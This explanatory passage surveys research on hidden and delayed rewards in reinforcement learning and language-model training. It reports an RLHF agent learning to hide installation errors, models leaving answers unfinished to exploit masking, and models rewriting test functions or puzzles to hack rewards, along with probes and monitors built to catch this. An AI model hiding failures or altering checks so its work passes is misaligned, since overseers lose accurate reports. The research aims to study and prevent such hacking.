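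The corridor is a simple *monitored Markov decision process*, a model that Parisi and others introduced in 2024. An ordinary *Markov decision process* consists of situations, called states, and actions. Each action produces a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version has two parts:

- The *environment* contains the task itself. Its states, actions and rewards are those of an ordinary Markov decision process.
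- The *monitor* determines whether the learner sees the environment's reward. It has its own states, such as a button that is on or off, and its own actions, such as asking a supervisor. It also has its own rewards, which are usually costs and always visible.

At each step, the monitor shows the learner either the true environment reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "not shown". The learner aims to maximise the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those it cannot see. In the corridor, the best behaviour is therefore to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the learner has to push the button a few times to discover this.

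Parisi and colleagues proposed Directed-E², a method that separates looking for information from earning rewards. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the smallest count is too low compared with the logarithm of the time elapsed, the learner goes to the state with that count and tries the corresponding action, whether or not it expects a reward. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. Since the logarithm grows slowly, the learner explores less and less. They prove that it eventually behaves optimally, provided that every environment reward is visible under some circumstances.

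### What a learner can guarantee when some rewards never appear

If a reward is never visible, a learner cannot learn its value, however much it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner choosing among three doors. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the learner can never see which. Both possibilities produce the same data, like the two worlds in the section on delay.

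The learner can still choose the behaviour with the best worst case, which is called the *minimax-optimal* policy. To find it, the learner assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. Here it takes the gold, which guarantees at least the value of the gold, but if the third door hides the treasure, the learner will never get it.

The difficulty is to know when a reward is permanently hidden and when it is merely rare. A learner that is pessimistic from the start may never look hard enough, just as the lender never returned to group A. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, it tries to earn reward. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the rewards it has seen at least once and assumes the worst about all others. In the other, it looks for rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts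 to see one, it estimates the chance of success at no more than

1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of caution. At β = 3, this is the highest chance for which n failures in a row would still have a 5% probability. It is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the learner gradually loses interest in rewards that do not appear.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number grows no faster than

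S × A × H/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, γ is the weight on future rewards, and ρ is the smallest revelation probability above zero. If the learner sees a reward one time in twenty instead of every time, the bound is twenty times as large. Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

In one test, the learner had to cross a grid to reach a treasure worth 1. Some squares on the way carried a penalty of 10 that the learner never saw. Elsewhere it could see rewards only while a monitor was on, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden penalties and turn the monitor off, even when the monitor showed only 5% of rewards. Directed-E² kept walking over the penalty squares because it never revised its random initial guesses about them. Across 48 benchmark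 tasks, Monitored MBIE-EB clearly beat Directed-E² in 43 and matched it in the other five. When the experimenters gave Monitored MBIE-EB a model of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy in the 5% version of the grid.

The comparison on hidden costs is somewhat unfair to Directed-E², which Parisi and colleagues designed for problems where every reward is sometimes visible. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² would also eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses were pessimistic. Their algorithm must count its visits to every state, so it works only when there are few enough states to list.

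Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) removed that restriction in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* by training a neural network to predict unseen rewards from visible ones. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a grid with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see the reward, but loses 0.2 for each step on which it asks.

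They compared this learner with two simpler ones. One replaced every ⊥ with zero, so watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 with a request and nothing without one, and it never stopped asking. The other ignored all steps with unseen rewards and learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. The learner with the reward network soon stopped asking and earned more than both.

The network also learned nearly optimal behaviour in some tasks where some of the rewards never appeared. This doesn't contradict the three-door example, because the network predicts similar rewards for similar situations, and in these tasks that was correct. In other tasks, it extrapolated wrongly and the robot behaved badly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this problem by sampling several reward models and optimising the robot's behaviour for the least favourable of them, which made the robot more cautious where it had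 seen no rewards.

### When the trained model influences what its evaluators see

Besides losing information through its own choices, a learner can affect what its teachers see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program infers from their choices how valuable each attempt was, and training makes the more valuable behaviour more likely. If the evaluators see only part of each attempt, the model learns from their judgements and also influences which outcomes are reported to them.

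*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value that an evaluator expects it to have after seeing the visible part. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as fully informed, so it maximises the average of G_obs instead of G. For each attempt, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, with each set to zero when it does not apply.

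Their theorem covers evaluators whose view depends on events in a fixed way, with no randomness. Suppose that RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy looks worse to the evaluator. Compared with the optimal policy, the selected one must then show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it looks better to the evaluator, and its average overestimation error is larger.
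- *Overjustification*: it is worth less, and its average underestimation error is smaller. It has given up some real value to make a better impression.

The proof uses the fact that the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, its average underestimation lower, or both. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive.

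Lang and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent installs two pieces of software and the evaluator reads only the log. The first installation succeeds and is worth 1. The second adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, each with probability one half. The agent can suppress error messages, which makes a failure worse by 1 because the user doesn't learn of it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure, for a total value of −5, or never tried, for a total of 1, and so gives the log an expected value of −2.

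| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second installation and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries it and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the first installation | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors. It would teach honest logging if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six, but such suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after the first. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4. Attempting the second installation and logging the result, which is probably a failure, is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt the second installation when it should stop.

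### Modelling what evaluators believe

Developers who know what evaluators believe can correct for those beliefs. In the example, they could treat a bad rating for a silent log as a rating of the two things the evaluator thought might have happened. This sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases different values would produce exactly the same ratings. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers can learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings.

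Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated evaluators in four versions of such tasks. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that version did not determine the values. They also prove that when the ratings determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

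*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs with a limited number of features, because nobody could write down beliefs about every possible sequence of events. The paper revisits a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the good rating as a rating of grasping and reward that.

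In this model, a rating is the sum of the values of the features the evaluator believes are present. Suppose the features are a successful grasp and a damaged table. If evaluators believe one video shows only the grasp and rate it 4, and believe another shows both and rate it 1, the grasp must be worth 4 and the damage −3. If they believe every video shows both or neither, the ratings determine only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the values are fully determined when the evaluators' beliefs, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers can use different features from the evaluators', as long as a linear formula can translate the developers' features into the evaluators'. Lang and Forré suggest taking such features from inside a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

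Evaluators also have beliefs about what the model will be able to do after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so an evaluator who overrates the car may teach it to take the short road, where it could go off the cliff. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the evaluator knew this and −8.5 when the evaluator assumed perfect control. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 when the evaluator knew this and 3.5 when the evaluator expected it to move at random half the time, a larger drop. Accurate beliefs did not always give the best result, because an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better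 when the evaluator assumed perfect control than when the evaluator knew the true figure.

Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a self-driving car that drove either well or recklessly, and asked them to compare pairs of other drives. Those who had seen the reckless video preferred cautious driving more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no introductory video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of the model's current behaviour before they give feedback, and warn that a developer could steer the ratings by leaving failures out of the sample.

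## How do late and missing outcomes distort the training of language models?

Developers train language models in mathematics and programming partly by trial and error. Hard problems usually take longer than easy ones, so their results arrive late, and some never arrive because the attempt hits a limit. The delay is therefore correlated with the outcome, even though nobody is deliberately withholding results.

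### Learning from rollouts

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt, such as a competition problem, and makes several complete attempts at it, called *rollouts*. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of successful rollouts and less likely to produce the text of unsuccessful ones.

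A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The rollout's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

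Each rollout's advantage depends on the group's average reward, so a missing rollout also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight short attempts and six of eight long ones. The average reward is 0.5. Before division by the standard deviation, the short attempts have an average advantage of −0.25 and the long ones +0.25, so training encourages the model to think for longer. If the system keeps only the short attempts, the average reward drops to 0.25 and their average advantage becomes zero, so the model no longer learns that longer attempts work better.

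### Training on whatever finishes first

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens per response varies widely. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built at the Chinese company Meituan. At one point in the experiments, the average response had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. If every processor had to wait for the longest response, a processor generating an average-length response would be idle for 88.5% of the round.

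Many systems therefore train *asynchronously*, with some processors generating rollouts while others update the model. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, fills each training batch with whichever rollouts finish next.

Training on rollouts as they finish favours short ones at first. For example, a system might have 100 slots, each of which starts a new rollout as soon as the previous one ends. If half of all rollouts take one minute and the other half take ten, about 100 finish in the first nine minutes, all of them short. In the long run, half of the finished rollouts are long, because every rollout that starts also finishes. The bias is therefore temporary, like the bias from bounded delays in a bandit problem, but the model has already learned from the early batches by the time it fades. If the system instead discards unfinished rollouts each time it fills a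 batch, and every batch takes less than ten minutes to fill, the long rollouts never finish and the bias is permanent.

The Upstage Solar Team (2026), in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, warns that an early bias toward short rollouts could teach a model a false connection between length and reward. Before the first update, its system generates several times as many rollouts as a batch needs, so that long ones have time to finish. For each batch, it then sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into bins and takes one from each bin, starting with those generated by the oldest version of the model. The system needs the initial surplus because length-balanced sampling can only choose among finished rollouts. The team presents the bias as a risk and does not measure its size.

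Length can distort training even when every rollout arrives. In *FlashREINFORCE*, the model makes one attempt per prompt, and its advantage is the reward minus the batch average. If training gives every token equal weight, a long rollout counts for more than a short one. The weighted advantages then add up to

Cov(reward, length)/(average length),

which is the covariance identity from the first section with length in place of visibility. Suppose a batch contains a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 3,000. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but their weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so the total is −0.25 and discouragement outweighs encouragement. When the *FlashREINFORCE* team switched a training run to this weighting, responses grew longer until, 150 updates later, the length limit cut off 45.3% of them. The average reward had barely moved, so it gave little warning. Giving every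 rollout equal weight makes the total zero again.

### Dropping, deferring or finishing long rollouts

The simplest way to avoid waiting for slow rollouts is to start more rollouts than the batch needs and abandon the rest once enough have finished. A rollout that takes longer than the round then has no chance of being observed, so positivity fails.

To estimate the harm this does, *DORA* examined rollouts that its own system had allowed to finish. Each prompt had 16 rollouts, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The variance of these rewards indicates how much GRPO can learn from the prompt, and is highest when about half of the answers are correct.

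| Correct answers out of 16 | Average variance of rewards | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.41 | 3,755 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.94 | 3,624 |
| 8 to 11 | 1.00 | 3,418 |
| 12 to 14 | 0.62 | 3,025 |
| 15 or 16 | 0.25 | 2,711 |

The team concludes that dropping long rollouts removes the most valuable training data, but the table supports a weaker claim. The hardest problems had the longest answers but the second-lowest variance, and answers to the most informative problems were only about a quarter longer than answers to the easiest. None of the training runs in the comparison dropped long rollouts, so the effect on the final model is an inference.

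*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead defers the slow prompts, alternating between short and long rounds. To get a batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each, a short round starts 160 prompts with ten answers each. It keeps the first 128 prompts to finish and the first eight answers to each. The other prompts join a queue, and when the queue is long enough, the system runs them together in a long round without discarding anything. In a test on programming problems, this made training 1.48 times as fast.

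Gao and colleagues' method discards the two slowest of every ten answers in a short round. If three of the ten are long, this lowers the share of long answers from 30% to 12.5%. Gao and colleagues argue that the method changes only the order of the training data, which is true of prompts, since each one is eventually used, but not of individual answers. They report almost the same accuracy as with ordinary synchronous training, which suggests that discarding slow answers did little harm in their experiments. It could matter more for problems on which long attempts succeed much more often than short ones.

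The third option is to let every rollout finish. DORA keeps several versions of the model running at once. A long rollout continues under the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest one. The system limits the number of versions to keep rollouts from becoming too old, and it retires the oldest version only after all its rollouts have finished and gone to training. On 128 processors, the system handled 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. Over 100 steps, its training reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, although it rose somewhat more slowly when rollouts could be up to three versions old.

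Other systems have the newest version of the model continue an unfinished rollout from where the old one stopped. This loses nothing, but different parts of the text then come from different versions. Solar Open 2 uses this method and ignores the parts from versions that are too old. If too little recent text remains, it drops the whole rollout, so it still loses some of the slowest ones.

Solar Open 2 also removes rollouts that failed because the test environment crashed. If more than half of a group remains, it repeats some of the remaining rollouts to restore the group's size. The removal avoids penalizing the model for crashes it didn't cause. But if the model's own code sometimes causes a crash and the system attributes the crash to the environment, the removal hides failures the model should learn from.

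### Filtering out stale rollouts

A rollout's *staleness* is the number of updates the model has had since it began generating the rollout. Developers often filter out stale rollouts because the current model might no longer behave the same way, so they can mislead training. But long rollouts take more time to generate, so they are staler on average. The filter therefore disproportionately removes long rollouts, which tend to come from harder problems.

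The *DORA* experiments show how easily the effect of harder problems can be mistaken for the effect of using an out-of-date model. Responses from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, and those from the previous version 55.6%. Being one version behind can explain very little of this 3.3-point gap, because the model's success rate was rising by only about 0.11 percentage points per update. The older responses were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, which suggests that they came from harder problems.

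*DORA* also found that the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. But it measured difficulty by how many of the same 16 answers were correct, so groups in the same difficulty band were bound to have similar success rates, whatever the effect of staleness. A fairer test would measure each problem's difficulty on a separate set of answers.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system rejects the stalest rollouts. It divides staleness into updates that occur while the model is still writing and updates that occur while the finished rollout waits for training. Writing time is a strong indicator of a problem's difficulty, unlike waiting time.

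When Li and colleagues filtered by the sum of the two parts in one experiment, the model's reward late in training was higher than with synchronous training, which filters nothing. In a separate test with a fixed model, they found that prompts with lower success rates tended to have staler rollouts. They suggest that the higher reward may partly reflect easier training data.

PACE, an alternative to the simple filter, counts waiting time in full but reduces the penalty for writing time when the model has changed little. It measures this change by comparing the updated model's probabilities for the text already written with the original ones. Suppose two rollouts each accumulated four updates of staleness during writing and one while waiting. The simple filter, which adds these together, gives both a score of 5. PACE might give a score close to 1 to the rollout whose probabilities barely changed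 and close to 5 to the one whose probabilities changed a lot. It also rejects more rollouts when many are waiting and fewer when the trainer is short of data.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Training method | Without tools | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, filtered by staleness | 39.2% | 45.8% |
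| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Filtering by staleness was much better than not filtering, so the benefit of fresher data outweighed the loss of harder problems. But without tools, filtered training had a higher training reward than synchronous training and lower test accuracy, so a developer who chose between them by training reward would have picked the worse one. Comparing models on a fixed set of problems avoids this mistake, because the filter cannot change which problems are in the set.

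### Is a cut-off answer wrong or unknown?

Training systems also limit the length of each answer. An answer that reaches the limit stops before giving a result, and the checker usually scores it as wrong. This is a censored outcome, since the cutoff shows only that the model had not finished.

Scoring an unfinished answer as a failure is correct if the model will have the same length limit in use. If the limit will be higher, some of these answers would have been right, and the score penalizes sound reasoning for its length. Developers who expect a higher limit often use *masking*, also called overlong filtering, so that the model learns nothing from a cut-off answer.

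*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when cut-off answers are scored as wrong, the success rate during training is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the success rate among those that do. Suppose 60% of answers finish and 60% of those are correct, for an overall rate of 36%. If the model learns to finish 90% of its answers but only 50% of the finished answers are correct, the overall rate rises to 45%.

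He and colleagues observed this pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off around 40% of answers. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because more answers finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply. Many of the newly finished answers probably belonged to harder problems, which had not counted in that average before, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse.

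They compared three ways of treating cut-off answers. The table gives the advantages, before division by the standard deviation, for an example group of ten answers, of which three are correct, three are wrong and four are cut off.

| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off answers as wrong | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Mask them, but count them as zeros in the group average | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
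| Mask them and leave them out of the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last rule deducts 0.5 for a wrong answer and nothing for an unfinished one. Under this rule, the limit cut off more and more answers as training continued. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues regard this as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring. The unfinished answers were missing not at random, and the model could influence which ones went missing. The second rule's results fell between those of the other two.

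When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for nearly every answer to finish, all three rules led to the same accuracy. Scoring cut-off answers as wrong also taught the model to write more concisely, so they did not use masking in their final system.

### Why masking helps at some limits and hurts at others

Other developers have reached different conclusions. In this table, 8K means about 8,000 tokens, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

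| Source | Model | Length limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* (2025) | 32 billion parameters | 20K | Masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36% |
| He and colleagues | 7 billion | 8K | No lasting benefit from masking |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 7 billion | 8K, 16K, 24K, then 32K | Masking helped clearly at 8K and less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and did harm at 32K |
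| Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent* | 14 billion | 8K, then 12K | Kept the 8K limit although it sometimes cut off more than 10% of answers; the model adapted and cut-offs became rarer |

The results from Liu and colleagues are the most informative because they cover four length limits in one series of experiments, and they point to two competing effects. Let t be the share of answers that the limit cuts off, and g the share of those that would have been correct with more room. Scoring every cut-off answer as wrong understates the model's success rate by t × g. Liu and colleagues report that about 30% of answers exceeded the 8K limit at the start. If half of those would have been correct, the error would be 15 percentage points. At 32K, t might be 2% and g only 10%, which gives an error of 0.2 points. Answers still unfinished at that length are less likely to be good, and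 *DAPO* notes that extremely long answers often contain gibberish and repetition.

Masking removes this error, but it also removes the model's incentive to finish within the limit. This can still help when the limit is tight, because the error is large, but a generous limit leaves hardly any error to remove, and the model loses a useful reason to be concise. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the reversal.

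The reversal is not very firmly established. At 32K tokens, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on AIME 2024, and the model trained with masking scored 70.2%. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points, so this difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger on a recent set of programming problems, where the model trained without masking scored 48.0% and the other 45.1%. It also kept its lead when both models had 64K tokens for each answer, so its conciseness did not stop it from using the extra tokens.

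It is harder to explain why masking helped Liu and colleagues at 8K but not He and colleagues, and neither experiment isolates the cause. Both teams tested their models with 32,000 tokens, but they started from different models, and Liu and colleagues used mostly simple problems at this stage. The effect may also depend on whether masked answers still count in the group average, as the three rules above show.

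*DAPO* also describes a compromise between masking and a full penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty for length. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily until it reaches 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5 of its reward of 1. Adding this rule raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%, but the developers added their improvements one after another, and the gain might have been different in another order. The gradual penalty discourages long answers before they reach the cut-off, while the checker can still determine whether they are correct.

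A tight limit early in training may help later. Liu and colleagues trained one model first at 8K and then at 16K, and another only at 16K. The 8K stage lowered the first model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but after the 16K stage it reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained only at 16K. They suggest that the short limit forces the model to compress its reasoning, which leaves more room for hard problems once the limit rises. A developer who judged the tight limit only by its immediate effect on accuracy would have rejected it.

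### Forecasts that can come true early but not fail early

Developers can also train and test language models on forecasts, with real events as the outcomes. The delay then depends on the outcome because of how people word the questions. "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but it usually cannot resolve as no until the deadline has passed. A set of the questions resolved so far will therefore contain too many yeses.

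Suppose a website opened 2,000 questions at the start of 2025. Half have a deadline at the end of 2026 and the other half at the end of 2030. In each half, 30% of the events will eventually happen, at times spread evenly over the period. By the end of 2026, the first half has produced 300 yeses and 700 noes. The second half has produced 100 yeses, because two of its six years have passed, and no noes, because its deadline hasn't arrived. Among all the resolved questions, 400 out of 1,100 are yeses, or 36%. A forecaster who correctly said 30% every time would appear to have guessed too low.

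The effect can be worse on a model in training, because the question includes the deadline. Every example that asks whether something will happen by 2030 has the answer yes, so the model may learn that events with distant deadlines are almost certain to happen. The bias reverses for questions like "Will the ceasefire last until 2030?", which can resolve early only as no.

Even a few early yeses can distort a test of *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Suppose 2% of the events in a test are early yeses that forecasters had given a 15% chance. These events alone raise the average outcome by 1.7 percentage points relative to the average forecast.

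The remedy is to select events by their scheduled date instead of the date they resolved. In the 2,000-question example, this means leaving out all 1,000 questions with a 2030 deadline until the end of 2030, including the 100 that already have an answer. The remaining questions have the correct yes rate of 30%. The scheduled date must be the one set when the question opened. If the website moves the date earlier when an event happens early, the filter will include the early yeses again.

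The drawback is that a developer has to wait years for the answers to long-range questions. The developer could instead ask all of them again with an earlier deadline. "Will X happen by the end of 2026?" has a known answer for all 1,000 questions, with 100 yeses and 900 noes. This uses the fact that 900 events have not happened yet, but it trains the model on two-year forecasts and doesn't show how well it predicts the remaining four years.

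### Questions written from the news

Forecasting websites do not produce enough questions to train a large model, so a developer might have another model write questions from news articles. This adds a further selection bias, because newspapers report events that happened much more often than events that didn't. An article about a minister's resignation can become "Will the minister resign by June?", but few articles report that a minister stayed in office. The wording of a question can also give away its answer. If a question about a deal names an obscure company and an exact sum, a model may learn that somebody probably wrote the question after the deal happened, so the answer is yes.

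Writing questions from articles published before the event removes this clue, but the developer still has to find out what happened. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and a search of later news confirms 95% of those events and half of the 70 non-events, but leaves the rest unclear. If the developer discards the unclear cases, about 28 or 29 yeses and 35 noes remain, and the yes rate appears to be 45%. Counting every unclear case as a no gives 28.5%, much closer to the true 30%. This works here because important events rarely go unreported, but it would fail for private decisions or events in places with little news coverage.

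## Can an overseer improve learning by withholding outcomes?

Withholding outcomes sometimes helps a learner. When a language model earns a reward by cheating, an overseer can keep that reward out of its training. A review website can show some visitors only part of the past reviews, so that they try options they would otherwise skip.

### Discarding a hack or scoring it as a failure

A *monitor* is a program that flags rollouts containing reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring. The overseer can discard the flagged rollouts, so that they have no effect on training, or penalise them by lowering their reward.

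In an example group of eight rollouts for the same problem, three are hacks, two are honest successes, and three are failures. The hacks and honest successes score 1, and the failures score 0. The table shows each rollout's advantage, which here is its score minus the group's average.

| | All rollouts kept | Hacks discarded | Hacks rescored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.375 | +0.6 | +0.75 |
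| Hack | +0.375 | no update | −0.25 |
| Failure | −0.625 | −0.4 | −0.25 |

If the overseer keeps every attempt with its original score, training reinforces hacks as strongly as honest work. Discarding the hacks stops this, and rescoring them as failures also discourages hacking. Rescoring gives honest successes more credit than discarding does, because it avoids a selection bias. In a group of eight attempts with two honest successes and three hacks, the true success rate is two in eight, since a hack is really a failed attempt. Discarding the hacks raises the apparent rate to two in five, so each honest success gets less credit.

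When hacks are very common, discarding them can leave nothing to learn from. If seven of eight rollouts are hacks and the other is an honest success, only the success remains, so its reward equals the average and its advantage is zero. Rescoring the hacks instead of discarding them would give the success an advantage of +0.875.

This all assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags one of the two honest successes in the original group, rescoring gives that rollout an advantage of −0.125 and so discourages honest work, whereas discarding only wastes the rollout. Both methods also strengthen any hack that the monitor misses. If it misses one of the three, that hack's advantage rises from +0.375 to +0.5 when the overseer discards the other two, and to +0.625 when the overseer rescores them.

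### Hacking under a perfect monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could hack the reward by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own. They repeated each condition ten times. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half their original rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

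The monitor was either a language model that judged the answers or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Penalties generally suppressed hacking better than discarding did, and larger penalties worked better. But in the harshest setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score for suspected hacking to as much as twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. This can happen because penalizing hacks lowers the average score. In the group of eight, if hacks score −1 instead of 0, the average falls to −0.125, and ordinary failures get a positive advantage.

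Wong and colleagues also tried discarding every hack, using the correct labels as a perfect monitor. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs because they counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own test and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in training, as did those that replaced it and failed even their own test. The correct answers earned the full reward, which reinforced everything in them, including the replaced test. A model that has learned to replace the test routinely will also do so on problems it can't solve, which produces hacks. The monitor discarded those hacks, so nothing in training discouraged them.

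Suppose that one of the two honest successes in the group of eight had also replaced the test function. If the overseer discards the hacks, the only remaining rollout with a replaced test has an advantage of +0.6, so training encourages replacing the test. If the overseer rescores the hacks, their three advantages of −0.25 cancel this rollout's +0.75.

Wong and colleagues suggest combining discarding with a monitor that flags answers more readily and so also catches most of these near misses. They tested this with a probe on medical questions, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. This approach, combined with easier training questions, reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Discarding worked slightly worse than a penalty on a third task, writing biographies.

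### Why other experiments favour discarding

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) reports that discarding suspect training steps worked better than punishment. The learner trains on a stored record of past steps, as the deep Q-learning programs that played Pong did. When a new step brings a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the learner with that step and one without it. It discards the step if the copy trained with it behaves worse, judged by the learner's current estimates of what is valuable.

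In one test, a learner in a small grid world was supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gave 5 points for moves that pushed it down. Storing the suspicious steps with a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them, because the punishments also affected the forecasts. A copy of the learner trained on many punished hacks won't take up hacking, so the forecast no longer shows where a new hack would lead. Penalties have this drawback in a method that relies on forecasts, but it doesn't apply to the experiments with language models. Discarding every step with a surprising reward, without using a forecast, also did worse because some of the surprises were legitimate.

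The learner's starting point also differs. Opryshko and colleagues first trained their learner on data without hacks, so its estimates of what was valuable were already reasonable, and discarding a hack didn't change them. In the programming experiment, the model kept learning from near misses that contained most of the hack.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), discarding examples of cheating before reinforcement learning worked better than penalizing cheating during it. The models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat, or "hack", by altering the puzzle or its test. Before reinforcement learning, they imitated 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters hacked in 96% of its answers. Taking 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 off a hack's reward of 1 brought hacking below 20%, and honest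 performance recovered. When the hacks were removed from the worked examples, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. A model copies worked examples without comparing them with one another, so removing a hack removes everything the model would have learned from it.

Taking off only 0.25 worked, even though a hack still scored 0.75 and a failure scored 0, because the effect of a score depends on the rest of the group. In a group of five honest successes and three such hacks, the average is 0.91 and each hack has an advantage of −0.16, so training discourages the hack. But if most honest attempts fail, 0.75 is above average and training reinforces the hack.

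The same comparison helps to explain why small penalties failed in the programming experiment. When hacking began, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average. With a penalty of half the reward for a correct answer, a hack still earned 2 points even if the monitor caught it every time. Honest attempts earned more on easier problems, where only 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked.

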